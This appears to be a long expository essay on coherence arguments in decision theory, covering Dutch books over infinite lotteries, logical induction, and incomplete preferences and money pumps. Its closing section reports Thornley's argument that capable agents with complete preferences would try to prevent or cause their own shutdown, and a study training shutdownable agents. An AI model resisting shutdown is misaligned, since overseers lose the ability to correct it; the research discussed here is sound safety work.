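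A second version of the argument includes unlimited harms. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1, −2.2, 4.84, −10.65, …, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. They contribute 0.5, −0.55, 0.605, −0.666, … to the expected value. If we pair the outcomes from the start, every pair is worse than nothing, so the agent should reject the lottery. If we set the first outcome aside and pair the rest, the first outcome and every later pair are better than nothing, so the agent should also accept it.

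Both versions rely on dominance across infinitely many cases, the principle that improving every case improves the whole. They also assume that the agent has preferences over every possible probability distribution, which the usual expected utility theorem doesn't require. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* notes that the theorem covers only finite lotteries and calls the extension to infinite ones a hypothesis.

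An agent can give up dominance when there are infinitely many cases, but this also has a drawback. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) point out that people who accept the St. Petersburg reasoning must value the gamble above every possible outcome. Whatever the gamble pays, its owner will then want to exchange the winnings for a new gamble, even for a fee of 100. The owner knows this beforehand, yet has no reason to pay 100 now to exchange the gamble for an identical one.

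An agent that keeps the principle can also lose money. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, whose prizes have no upper limit. Whatever either ticket turns out to be worth, the other is worth at least a seventh more on average. An agent that reasons case by case pays a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back.

### Bounding utility or restricting the bets

Bounded utility blocks the arguments of McGee and Christiano, and an agent with bounded utility can still always want more. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* suggests a utility of 1 − e^(−x) for x units of fun, which keeps rising but never reaches 1. But the bound changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with 0.7 units has a utility just above 0.5, so it would refuse to stake them on an even chance of any prize, however large. Yudkowsky considers such a bound a hack that replaces the agent's values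 with different ones. Arntzenius and colleagues likewise see nothing incoherent in someone who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough.

Bounding utility doesn't solve every problem with infinitely many decisions either. Yudkowsky imagines an agent with utility bounded at 1 that can take 0.50 today or wait for 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

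The alternative is to leave the agent's utilities unchanged and consider only lotteries with finite expected utility. Several commenters on Christiano's post favour something like this, and it excludes his lottery. It doesn't exclude the gamble that pays n, so the agent must also accept the continuity rule, which sets that gamble's price at 2. The agent may miss an opportunity by refusing to trade in the excluded lotteries, but refusing doesn't expose it to a loss.

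An agent can refuse a St. Petersburg gamble more easily than it can rule out the possibility of facing one. Christiano replies that a realistic agent with unbounded utilities should give some probability to facing such a gamble, and that all its decisions then have infinite expected utility. One commenter argues that this is unavoidable for an agent with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, some of those hypotheses describe a St. Petersburg gamble in its own utilities.

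Restricting the bets is therefore the smaller concession when the question is which trades an agent should accept. It is not enough for an agent whose own forecasts include unlimited stakes, and bounded utility protects that agent more reliably. But a proponent of the argument about advanced agents who assumes bounded utility is making a prediction about what such agents want. Savage's axioms do imply that utility is bounded, but *Utility need not be bounded* objects that it is circular to choose the axioms because they imply a bound and then cite them as evidence for it. The four axioms that Bales lists imply no bound, so the proponent would have to give a separate defence of dominance across infinitely many cases.

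## Agents and exploiters with finite means

A real agent places finitely many bets and settles each one on a finite observation, such as reading a meter to a few digits or watching a machine for some number of days. A proponent of the argument about advanced agents can therefore reply that no actual agent will face de Finetti's lottery or the 1/n gamble. A standard fact about infinite sequences supports much of this reply for bets on whole numbers, but it helps less when trading has no last date.

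### Bets that finitely many bits can settle

Suppose each state is an endless string of bits, and the agent bets only on events that depend on finitely many bits. It can bet that the third bit is a 1, or that the first hundred bits contain more 1s than 0s, but not that infinitely many bits are 1s. If it prices every such event coherently, exactly one countably additive probability matches those prices.

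By de Finetti's theorem, the prices already form a finitely additive probability. They could break countable additivity only if some event A of this kind consisted of infinitely many exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, all of them possible and of the same kind. No event splits up in this way:

1. Suppose that no finite number of the events covers A. Then for every m, some string in A lies outside A₁, …, A_m. Choose one and call it the mth string.
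2. Infinitely many of the chosen strings begin with the same bit. Infinitely many of those agree on the second bit as well, and so on. The shared bits spell out an endless string x.
3. Finitely many bits decide whether a string is in A, and some chosen string agrees with x on all of them. So x is in A.
4. Finitely many bits also decide whether a string is in A₅. Infinitely many chosen strings agree with x on those bits, and all but the first four chosen strings lie outside A₅. So x is outside A₅, and by the same reasoning it is outside every other event on the list.
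5. This is impossible, because the events together make up A. So finitely many of them cover A, and nothing is left for the rest.

Mathematicians call this property compactness. By a standard theorem, the probability then has exactly one extension to events that depend on infinitely many bits, such as "half of all the bits are ones".

Strong arbitrage also stops being a separate problem from Dutch books. A finite combination of these bets has only finitely many possible results, so an exploiter who gains in every state is guaranteed at least the smallest of those gains, which makes the combination a Dutch book.

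### A state for "zeros forever"

The earlier examples seem to contradict this result, because bits can also describe whole numbers. We can write the number n as n zeros followed by a 1 and then only zeros, like a log that records a 0 for each day a machine runs, a 1 when it fails, and zeros from then on.

| Days before failure | Log | Agent's loss if it gives away the 1/n gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 … | 1.00 |
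| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 … | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 … | 0.20 |
| Never fails | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 … | 0 |

The last string stands for no number, but every finite part of it could be the start of a log that does. In de Finetti's lottery, the agent prices each number at 0, so it must pay 1 for a ticket on "the first k bits are zeros", whatever k is. The only countably additive probability that fits these prices assigns probability 1 to zeros forever. An agent that considers every number equally likely therefore prices finite bets exactly as if it were sure the machine will never fail. The agent with half its probability missing prices them as if there were an even chance that the machine will never fail.

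The agent that gives away the 1/n gamble now has a state in which it loses nothing, and its price of 0 means it is certain of that state. Dubins's two-trade exploitation also fails, because after tails the machine would keep announcing zeros and the exploiter would never hear a complete number.

### When the extra state is legitimate

Adding the string of zeros is reasonable if nothing the agent knows rules it out. Someone watching a machine can't learn on any day that it will run forever, and can't assume beforehand that it will eventually stop.

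If somebody has already drawn a number and sealed it in an envelope, however, the agent knows that the string contains a 1. A finite stretch of bits can confirm this but can't refute it, so the compactness argument doesn't cover this event. If the agent prices a ticket on "there is a 1 somewhere" at 1 and a ticket on each number at 0, its prices are coherent, but no countably additive probability fits them.

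To keep the result, the proponent would have to exclude that ticket, although open-ended contracts are common. Life insurance, for example, pays out whenever the insured person dies. It would help if the agent knew how many digits fit on the paper, because there would then be finitely many states, and pricing every number at 0 would allow a Dutch book. An agent that knows only that some limit exists still faces the lottery.

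The extra states also depend on which questions a finite observation can answer. If the first bit records whether the number is even, and zeros and a one follow as before, there are two endless strings to add, one "even" and one "odd". An agent that prices every number at 0 and "even" at 1/2 then gives each string a probability of 1/2. In the original code, no finite number of bits determines whether an endless row of zeros is "even", so the agent's price for "even" has no counterpart.

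Compactness doesn't help in the example of the coin and the upward-drifting asset, because the states there are already strings of rises and falls and the agent's probability Q is already countably additive. Q and the fair coin imply different long-run proportions of rises and falls, and coherent prices for finite patterns can't resolve that difference.

### Arbitrage at a fixed resolution

Albanese builds the whole theory from the prices of finitely many gambles at a fixed resolution, such as a grid of possible share prices spaced 2^(−m) apart. Continuous quantities appear only as limits of finer and finer grids, with explicit bounds on the error.

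His main argument for this is that a computer can then decide every question in the theory. At a given resolution, the existence of an arbitrage depends on finitely many numbers. The computer can calculate exactly if these numbers are fractions, and can track the rounding error if they are not. The general form of de Finetti's theorem relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which provides no such calculation.

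Albanese says that a claim about all resolutions at once has to be proved, and that only its individual instances can be computed. He thinks computing those instances is enough for applications, since users need answers at some resolution and never in the limit.

With a fixed drift of 0.5, the coin's market passes the test for arbitrage at every deadline, yet an exploiter can make his profit as close to certain as he likes by choosing a late enough deadline. Albanese acknowledges that his algorithm doesn't relate its results at one resolution to those at the next. To prove that prices converge, he assumes that the computed objects stay within the same bounds at every resolution. His theorem concerns finer grids rather than later deadlines, but the coin fails a similar requirement. After 100 tosses, the ratio of a pattern's probability under Q to its probability under the fair coin ranges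 from about 10^(−30) to 4 × 10^17, and the range widens with further tosses.

### Exploiters with limited computing power

Even with finitely many bets, an agent can pass de Finetti's test for coherence only if it knows every mathematical fact on which it bets. Suppose it prices a bet on "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.10. The digit is the same in every logically possible state, so anyone who has calculated it can take the right side of the bet and be certain to win. The only coherent price is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not.

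Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this test with one that a computer program can pass:

1. On each day, the agent posts prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true.
2. A slow process of deduction publishes a growing list of theorems.
3. Traders see the prices and place orders. A trader's computing time on day n can grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n³.
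4. On each day, one values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". We can call these assignments the open worlds.
5. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days and all open worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

An agent that no such trader exploits is a *logical inductor*. By contrast, suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader is never more than 4.50 behind, and from day 10 is ahead by 0.50 for every share owned. The trader has gained 500 after 1,000 days and gains another 0.50 every day after that, without end.

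The trader can profit from sentences that no one can prove. *Logical Induction* describes one who pays 5 in total for 10 shares in each of two undecidable sentences, priced at 0.20 and 0.30. Once a theorem establishes that at least one of the sentences is true, his shares are worth at least 10 in every open world.

The size of a trader's order must also change continuously with the price. Otherwise, no price would be safe for the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50". Traders would buy it at any price below 0.50, when it is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false. With continuous orders, traders who buy at low prices and sell at high prices must do neither at some price in between.

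Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program works through a list of all efficient traders, gives them budgets, and merges them into a single trader. Each day the program searches for prices at which this merged trader can make almost no profit. Levine suggests using such prices in AI, where an agent that can read another program's source code may need to estimate whether that program will cooperate before it can prove anything either way.

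*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that a weaker kind of protection is possible. For any given computable trader, some computable sequence of prices makes every position he takes lose money. But each sequence is built for one trader, and the paper doesn't find one that makes all of them lose. A logical inductor uses a single sequence of prices to prevent every efficient trader from making unlimited gains, though traders may still make some profit.

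### Comparison with the limit on profit in finance

This test resembles "no unbounded profit with bounded risk", the condition Kardaras studied in markets. Both allow some profit and limit the trader's losses, but they differ in most other respects.

| | No unbounded profit with bounded risk | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Every strategy in the market model | Strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time |
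| Limit on losses | The same for every trader | Finite, but possibly different for each trader |
| When a large profit counts | If its probability under the reference measure stays above some fixed level | If it occurs in some open world |
| What the condition forbids | Ever larger profits from a series of strategies | Unlimited profit for a single trader |
| Period | Up to a final date | Endless |

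The fourth difference makes logical induction much more lenient. *Logical Induction* mentions that on day 17 an inductor might price a sentence ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12. A trader who buys the first and sells the second collects 0.11 and can never owe more than he receives. In finance, this Dutch book alone would violate the condition, because traders could repeat it on any scale. It doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because each trader makes only a finite profit that day, even if one takes a million units and another a billion.

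Logical induction holds agents to a stricter standard, because it counts profits in every world the deductive process hasn't ruled out. Suppose the process never proves or refutes a sentence, and the agent's price for it tends to 0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. He never spends more than 1 in total, but the number of shares he owns grows without limit, and each pays 1 in a world where the sentence is true. Such worlds are never ruled out, so this counts as exploitation even if the sentence is false, and a logical inductor's price can't tend to 0. Under a reference measure that gave the sentence probability zero, the same shares would be worthless.

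The argument about agents had no reference measure, but none is needed here because the published theorems determine which worlds remain open. The inductor also has some protection in the coin example. If the bits are sentences whose truth values the theory doesn't constrain, the inductor's limiting prices give every finite pattern at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any computable forecasting rule gives it. The fair coin is one such rule, so an inductor that traded at its limiting prices would resemble the agent that gave the fair coin a weight of 1%, and an exploiter's expected winnings would have an upper limit.

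The limit on computing power matters most when the exploiter is another advanced agent. The inductor needs more computing time than any of the traders it is protected against, and the criterion offers no protection against a trader that uses more than polynomial time. "Logical Induction" notes that other limits would work too, with a looser limit giving a better reasoner that takes longer to run. Under any such limit, "cannot be exploited" means "cannot be exploited by a certain kind of exploiter", which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's forecast that a machine will consider "all possible vulnerabilities".

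### What holds in the limit, and what holds today

The price of each sentence must converge. If it fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60, gaining at least 0.20 each time.

The limiting prices are coherent by a similar argument, and they form a countably additive probability. The compactness result applies because an open world is in effect an infinite sequence of bits, one for each basic sentence, and every compound sentence depends on finitely many of them.

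Some guarantees concern the inductor's day-by-day prices. If a fast program prints an endless list of theorems, the inductor's price on day n for the nth theorem approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof appears much later. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

None of this constrains an inductor's prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it an inductor. It could price every sentence at 0 on day 23, or on each of its first million days, and so give away shares in "1 + 1 = 2". No finite record of prices can therefore show whether an agent meets the criterion. There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to become reliable, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem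 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, adds that the algorithm doesn't choose what to think about, which an agent with a decision to make would have to do.

So the criterion does lead to a countably additive probability, but the agent need not hold it on any day.

That probability may also fail to be countably additive over the ordinary whole numbers. For example, a program may never halt even though the axioms can't prove this. For each n, running the program for n steps refutes "it halts at step n", so the limiting price of that sentence is 0. The limiting price of "it halts at some step" is above 0, because no theorem excludes it. These prices have the same form as those in de Finetti's lottery.

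They still fit a countably additive probability because some open worlds contain "non-standard" numbers, which obey the axioms of arithmetic but are larger than every ordinary whole number. In those worlds the program halts after a non-standard number of steps. Like the string of zeros, these worlds are extra states that no finite observation rules out. However, for every computable function f, the inductor's price on day n for "the program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

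An agent whose probabilities were countably additive over the ordinary numbers would become certain that the program never halts. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof that no computable method can approximate beliefs that always become certain in such cases, are coherent in a weak sense, and avoid certainty about statements that nobody can prove or refute. A computable agent therefore has to give up one of these properties, and the inductor gives up certainty about true generalizations.

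### How hard it is to find a Dutch book

If we ignore the endless future and there are finitely many states, Albanese's calculation determines whether an agent's present prices allow a Dutch book. But the number of states can be enormous. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, and 300 have more than 10^90.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Suppose an agent prices each of K conditions on a school timetable at 1. If some timetable meets them all, assigning probability 1 to that timetable fits the prices. If none does, an exploiter can sell the agent a ticket on each condition, collecting K and paying out at most K − 1. Checking the prices for a Dutch book therefore means checking whether the conditions are compatible, which is the satisfiability problem. This problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly in every case would yield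 fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The general problem of checking coherence is also NP-complete.

Proving that prices are coherent is often easier than proving that they are not. For K prices, a probability on at most K + 1 states is enough to prove coherence, and anyone can check it. A Dutch book is also short, but confirming that it wins in every state may require searching all the states, so an exploiter could hold a winning set of bets and have no quick way to find out.

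### Traders who combine only a few propositions

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) ranks traders by how many propositions they can combine in one trade. At level 2, a trader can compare a statement with its negation, or compare two phrasings of the same statement. At level 3, a trader can also use simple inferences, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

For example, any two of the football ticket prices (0.5, 0.3 and 0.3) are coherent together. A trader who can combine at most two tickets therefore cannot make a sure profit, but one who can combine three gains 0.10 for certain by selling one of each.

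For any finite limit on how many bets a trader can combine, an agent can be safe from traders within that limit but exploitable by one who can combine more. If an agent prices each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery at 0, a trader who combines at most 99 tickets can't exploit it, since a ticket left out might win. A trader who combines all 100 gets them for free and collects 1. De Finetti's lottery has infinitely many tickets, so no trader who combines finitely many can exploit the agent, but a trader who combines all of them can. The gap between finite and infinite exploitation is therefore an extreme case of the gap between weaker and stronger finite exploiters.

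The time needed to check any fixed level grows only polynomially with the number of propositions. A set of 1,000 propositions has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and each is a small problem. Dragonevskiy measures an agent's exploitability as the largest guaranteed profit from trades with a total size of 1. To make its prices coherent, the agent must change at least one price by at least this amount, but it doesn't need to change any price by more. For example, if the agent prices a claim at 0.70 and its negation at 0.40, a trader can sell half a share of each, receive 0.55 and pay out 0.50. Lowering both prices by 0.05 removes the profit.

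This correction also improves the agent's forecasts. If we measure error by the squared distance between prices and results, the old prices have a total error of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The new prices have errors of 0.245 and 0.845. Dragonevskiy proves that an agent that moves to the nearest prices that pass the test at some level improves its score in every state. An agent that can't run the full test can therefore still improve its forecasts with a partial one.

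Small faults can add up over a long argument. Suppose an agent prices a first claim at 0.99 and each of ten links, "if this claim, then the next", at 0.99 as well. Coherence then requires a price of at least 0.89 for the last claim. If the agent passes the test at each link only to within 0.01, that minimum falls to 0.79. Dragonevskiy suggests that the same tests expose overconfidence in the conclusion, but they do so only to a limited extent, because a price of 0.99 for the last claim remains coherent however long the chain is. The odd-numbered links can all fail in one state with probability 0.01, and the even-numbered links in another state with the same probability. The last claim then has to be false in only one of these states.

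Some faults at the lowest level have nothing to do with computing power. Dragonevskiy imagines a language model that learns from two equally common groups of authors, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. The first group writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 gains 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy argues that when a user asks the question, the wording carries no evidence about the claim, in reply to the possible objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence about who is writing.

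He concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. That doesn't follow from the hardness result, which is about checking prices that are already given. An agent could store a thousand imagined states and price each proposition at the share of them in which it is true. Its prices would be quick to calculate and coherent at every level.

The difficulty returns when the agent must account for what it has learned. To store even one state that fits a long list of known conditions, it has to solve the timetable problem. If it stores states that violate some of the conditions, its prices remain coherent, but anyone who knows those conditions can trade against it without risk. Omohundro exempts weaknesses that take too many resources to remove, and this may be one of them.

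## What unexploitable prices leave open about an agent's beliefs and preferences

Even if an agent passes every test described so far and a countably additive probability fits all its prices, that probability may differ from its beliefs. The agent may also decline to quote a single price for each gamble, or have no preference at all between some outcomes. Passing the tests may therefore not be enough to justify describing the agent by what it believes and wants, as in the argument about advanced agents. These problems arise even with two or three states, so none of the repairs to the infinite case removes them.

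### Prices that combine belief and need

An earlier example had a share that costs 1 today and will be worth either 2 or 1/2, with equal chances. The probability that fits this price gives a fall 2/3, although everyone agrees that the chance is 1/2. Nau and McCardle explain how an agent can hold that belief and still be content with the price. If the agent believes that state s has probability p(s), and an extra unit of money in that state is worth m(s) to it, then its price for a small ticket on s is

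π(s) = p(s) × m(s) / Σ p(r) × m(r), summing over all states r.

Suppose the agent thinks a fall and a rise are equally likely, but money is worth twice as much to it after a fall. It then prices a ticket on a fall at (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3, and a ticket on a rise at 1/3. Finance theorists call these prices *risk-neutral probabilities*, because an agent that valued money equally in both cases would quote them only if it believed a fall had probability 2/3.

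An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth is in this position if it keeps half its wealth in the share and half in cash. For each unit it starts with, it ends with 1.50 after a rise and 0.75 after a fall, and with this utility function an extra penny is worth twice as much to someone half as rich. Agents with the same utility function but other beliefs choose other holdings when the share costs 1, and they all arrive at the same ticket price:

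| Believed chance of a rise | Part of wealth in the share | Wealth after a rise | Wealth after a fall | Price of a ticket on a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.667 |

An agent that priced the ticket higher would sell shares until its price fell to 2/3. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler called this kind of agreement "startling and unreasonable", because it makes people's real opinions very hard to extract from their bets. Nau and McCardle are less troubled, because an agent's behaviour in a market depends only on the product of its belief and its need.

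The product isn't enough to predict what the agent will do outside that market. Suppose the agent in the middle row lowers its price for a ticket on a fall from 2/3 to 1/2. It may have come to think that a rise is twice as likely as a fall, or it may have sold its shares. In such cases, Nau and McCardle write, "learning would be indistinguishable from hedging". To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know the agent's utility function and its wealth in every state. This is hardest for the events we most want an agent's opinion on, because it often has the most at stake in them.

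The same doubt applies to the coin and the drifting asset. When the drift is 0.5, the probability of a rise that fits the price is 0.25. An agent might quote that price because it wrongly believes a rise has probability 0.25, or because it knows the coin is fair but values money three times as much after a fall as after a rise.

### Agents that buy low and sell high

So far the agent has had to quote one price at which it would both buy and sell. The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, developed a theory of probability that drops this requirement. An agent's *lower price* for a gamble is the most it will pay, and its *upper price* is the least it will accept when selling. For the football tickets, these might be:

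| Ticket | Lower price | Upper price |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Draw | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Away win | 0.15 | 0.25 |

An exploiter who sells the agent one of each ticket collects 0.80 and owes 1. If he buys one of each instead, he pays 1.10 and receives 1. The agent is safe because a probability such as (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) fits between its prices. If the agent raised its lower prices to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, they would total 1.05, no probability would fit, and the exploiter could sell the agent all three tickets for a certain gain of 0.05.

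In general, an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability gives every gamble an expected payoff between its lower and upper prices. Nau and McCardle prove this for finitely many states, using the same kind of separation argument. The exploiter can no longer reverse a trade at the same price, so the exploiter's achievable gains form a wedge rather than a plane. Under the separating weights, the agent's expected gain on each trade it accepts is therefore at least zero, not exactly zero as before. With infinitely many bounded gambles, Walley's version of the theorem must again allow probabilities that are only finitely additive.

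Usually many probabilities fit the agent's prices, and the agent doesn't have to choose among them. In the example of the share with three possible payoffs, any price for the new claim strictly between 0 and 0.50 was free of arbitrage. An agent that will pay nothing for the claim and sell it only at 0.50 or more is equally safe, without committing to a particular probability. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) extends this to utilities. If completeness is dropped from a standard set of axioms for expected utility, the agent is represented by a set of probabilities and utilities rather than one of each.

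Nau and McCardle think most real people don't have exact prices for everything. If everybody did, they argue, any two people who met by chance would start betting and bartering at once.

The gap between the two prices can make an agent miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose it will pay at most 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and at most 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A stranger offers it the first ticket at 0.45 and, after it declines, the second at 0.45. Both tickets together would have cost 0.90 and paid 1, so an agent that judges each offer alone forgoes 0.10, though it loses nothing it already had.

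Writers about AI disagree about whether that counts as exploitation. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak property, that nobody can pump the system for money, from a strong one, that the system never passes up a sure gain. The speaker who defends Wentworth's view expects many real systems to have the weak property and few to have the strong one. In the argument about advanced agents, exploitation means losing something of value, so the argument supports only the weak property.

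### Preferences with gaps

An agent that will neither buy nor sell a ticket at 0.45 has no preference between trading and not trading. Completeness allows this only if the agent is exactly indifferent, in which case a one-penny bonus would make it prefer to trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

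In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices, which leave it worse off by its own standards than some alternative. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a related one by Savage connect expected utility with lists of axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems involve losses but constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness in his original derivation.

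To show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation, one needs a series of trades that hurts agents with preference gaps. The usual candidate uses the options A, B, and A−, which is A minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. It has lost a dollar, and neither swap went against its preferences.

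The agent could also have refused either swap, and Thornley's answer depends on this. The agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If it has swapped A for B, it will then refuse to swap B for A−.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, the policy never makes it refuse a trade it wants. Suppose it holds B, which is no worse than anything it has given up, and somebody offers it an option C that it prefers to B. The policy forbids C only if the agent once gave up some X that it prefers to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to B, which contradicts the assumption that B is no worse than anything it has given up.

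### Can an exploiter push an agent across a gap?

Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two goods should not object to swapping them, so an exploiter can move it across the gap in whichever direction completes a cycle. In his view, this argument establishes completeness, the complete class theorem establishes the rest, and together they form a coherence theorem. He added that one can always defend a claim like Thornley's by pointing to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He challenged Thornley to describe something powerful that steers the future, can't be viewed as maximizing expected utility, and still avoids dominated choices.

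Thornley answered that an agent with his policy, however powerful, does object to the second swap. Without complete preferences, the agent has no single utility function. The proof of the complete class theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it represents policies as lists of utilities and separates them with a plane. The rock is also a poor comparison, since one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete.

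The policy changes what an agent does in cases where nobody is trying to exploit it. In Thornley's example, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for a slightly improved B. An expected utility maximizer willing to swap in both directions would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would accept the improved B.

Someone defending the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility could still find a utility function for this agent by treating "A, after an earlier swap" as a different outcome from A. Bales points out that this works for any pattern of behaviour, even a cycle. For example, someone who pays a penny for each swap from an apple to a banana, to a carrot and back to an apple may want different foods at different times. If we allow such redescriptions, the claim rules out no behaviour, so its defender must first limit what the agent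 can care about.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book defending money pump arguments, objects that the policy is irrational. When the agent chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available, so its earlier availability gives the agent no reason to reject A−. If rationality requires ignoring lost options, the original trade counts against gaps. But the argument about AI is a prediction of how machines will behave, and a machine can remember what it turned down and act on that memory even if doing so is irrational.

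Thornley notes that an agent with cyclic preferences can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but that it must then at some point choose an option it likes less. An agent with gaps in its preferences only has to use its plan as a tiebreaker.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also force a choice between two attractive principles, as Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The first is independence, one of the four listed axioms. The second is that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first lottery to some outcome of the second.

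The conflict arises for an agent that judges options by two utility functions and prefers one option to another only when it scores higher on both. Option X scores 3 and 0, option Y scores 0 and 3, and option Z scores 1 and 1. X and Y each score higher than Z on one function and lower on the other, so the agent has a preference gap between Z and each of them. But a coin toss between X and Y averages 1.5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to Z, even though it knows it won't prefer the result to Z. This is odd, but it causes no loss that an exploiter could collect.

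### A committee that signs a contract

Preference gaps arise naturally in groups. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders is unexploitable even though no single utility function describes it. He suggested that we might model many unexploitable systems as committees in which any member can veto a trade.

He later changed his mind. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two people who share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. Their utilities are:

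| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They can do better by signing a contract in advance to waive these vetoes.

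The terms depend on which offers they expect. Suppose that over 100 evenings they will have 20 chances to turn mushroom into anchovy and 40 chances to turn anchovy into pepperoni. If both always waive their vetoes, John gains 60 in total and David gains nothing. If John always waives his veto but David waives his at random with probability 1/2, then on average 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each man gains 20.

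Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any system that prefers B to A and has a preference gap between C and each of them. Such a system can randomly fill in the missing preferences in a way that shifts probability from A to B and leaves the probability of C unchanged. They conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to rewrite themselves as utility maximizers. They also list weaknesses in the argument, including its assumptions that the two men in the example ignore the future when they consider an offer but think carefully about it when they sign the contract, and that they agree on which offers are likely.

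*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. The agent compares whole plans rather than single trades. At each point it rejects any plan worse than another available one, and if several remain, it avoids those that were worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. In any finite decision tree, such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. The result holds under uncertainty and on several accounts of how an agent should treat its own future choices. The pizza committee loses because it refuses every swap between options it does not rank, whereas Petersen's agent can make such swaps when they belong to a better plan.

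Critics worry that after enough choices this agent will behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect called "trammelling". Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water. For agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, he proves that in certain cases trammelling occurs only if new options appear, and that its extent is then limited by the number of mutually incomparable options. One commenter on Petersen's post objects that the rule just puts all the trammelling at the beginning, when the agent settles on a plan.

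That objection matters to anyone who watches the agent after it has chosen, because from then on some utility function will describe what it does. It doesn't help predict the choice, because no utility function fixed in advance would show which way the mule will go.

### Gaps as a safety feature

Much of the interest in this dispute comes from the problem of building AI agents that people can switch off. Thornley argues that useful agents with complete preferences will often care whether somebody presses the off switch, and so will try to prevent or cause it. If agents can have gaps in their preferences without being exploitable, engineers could give them a gap between being switched off early and being switched off late. Wentworth and Lorell thought their contracts had ruled this out, which is why Petersen set out to answer them.

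Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds and fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, so the systems learned to vary the length at random while doing as well as they could for each length.

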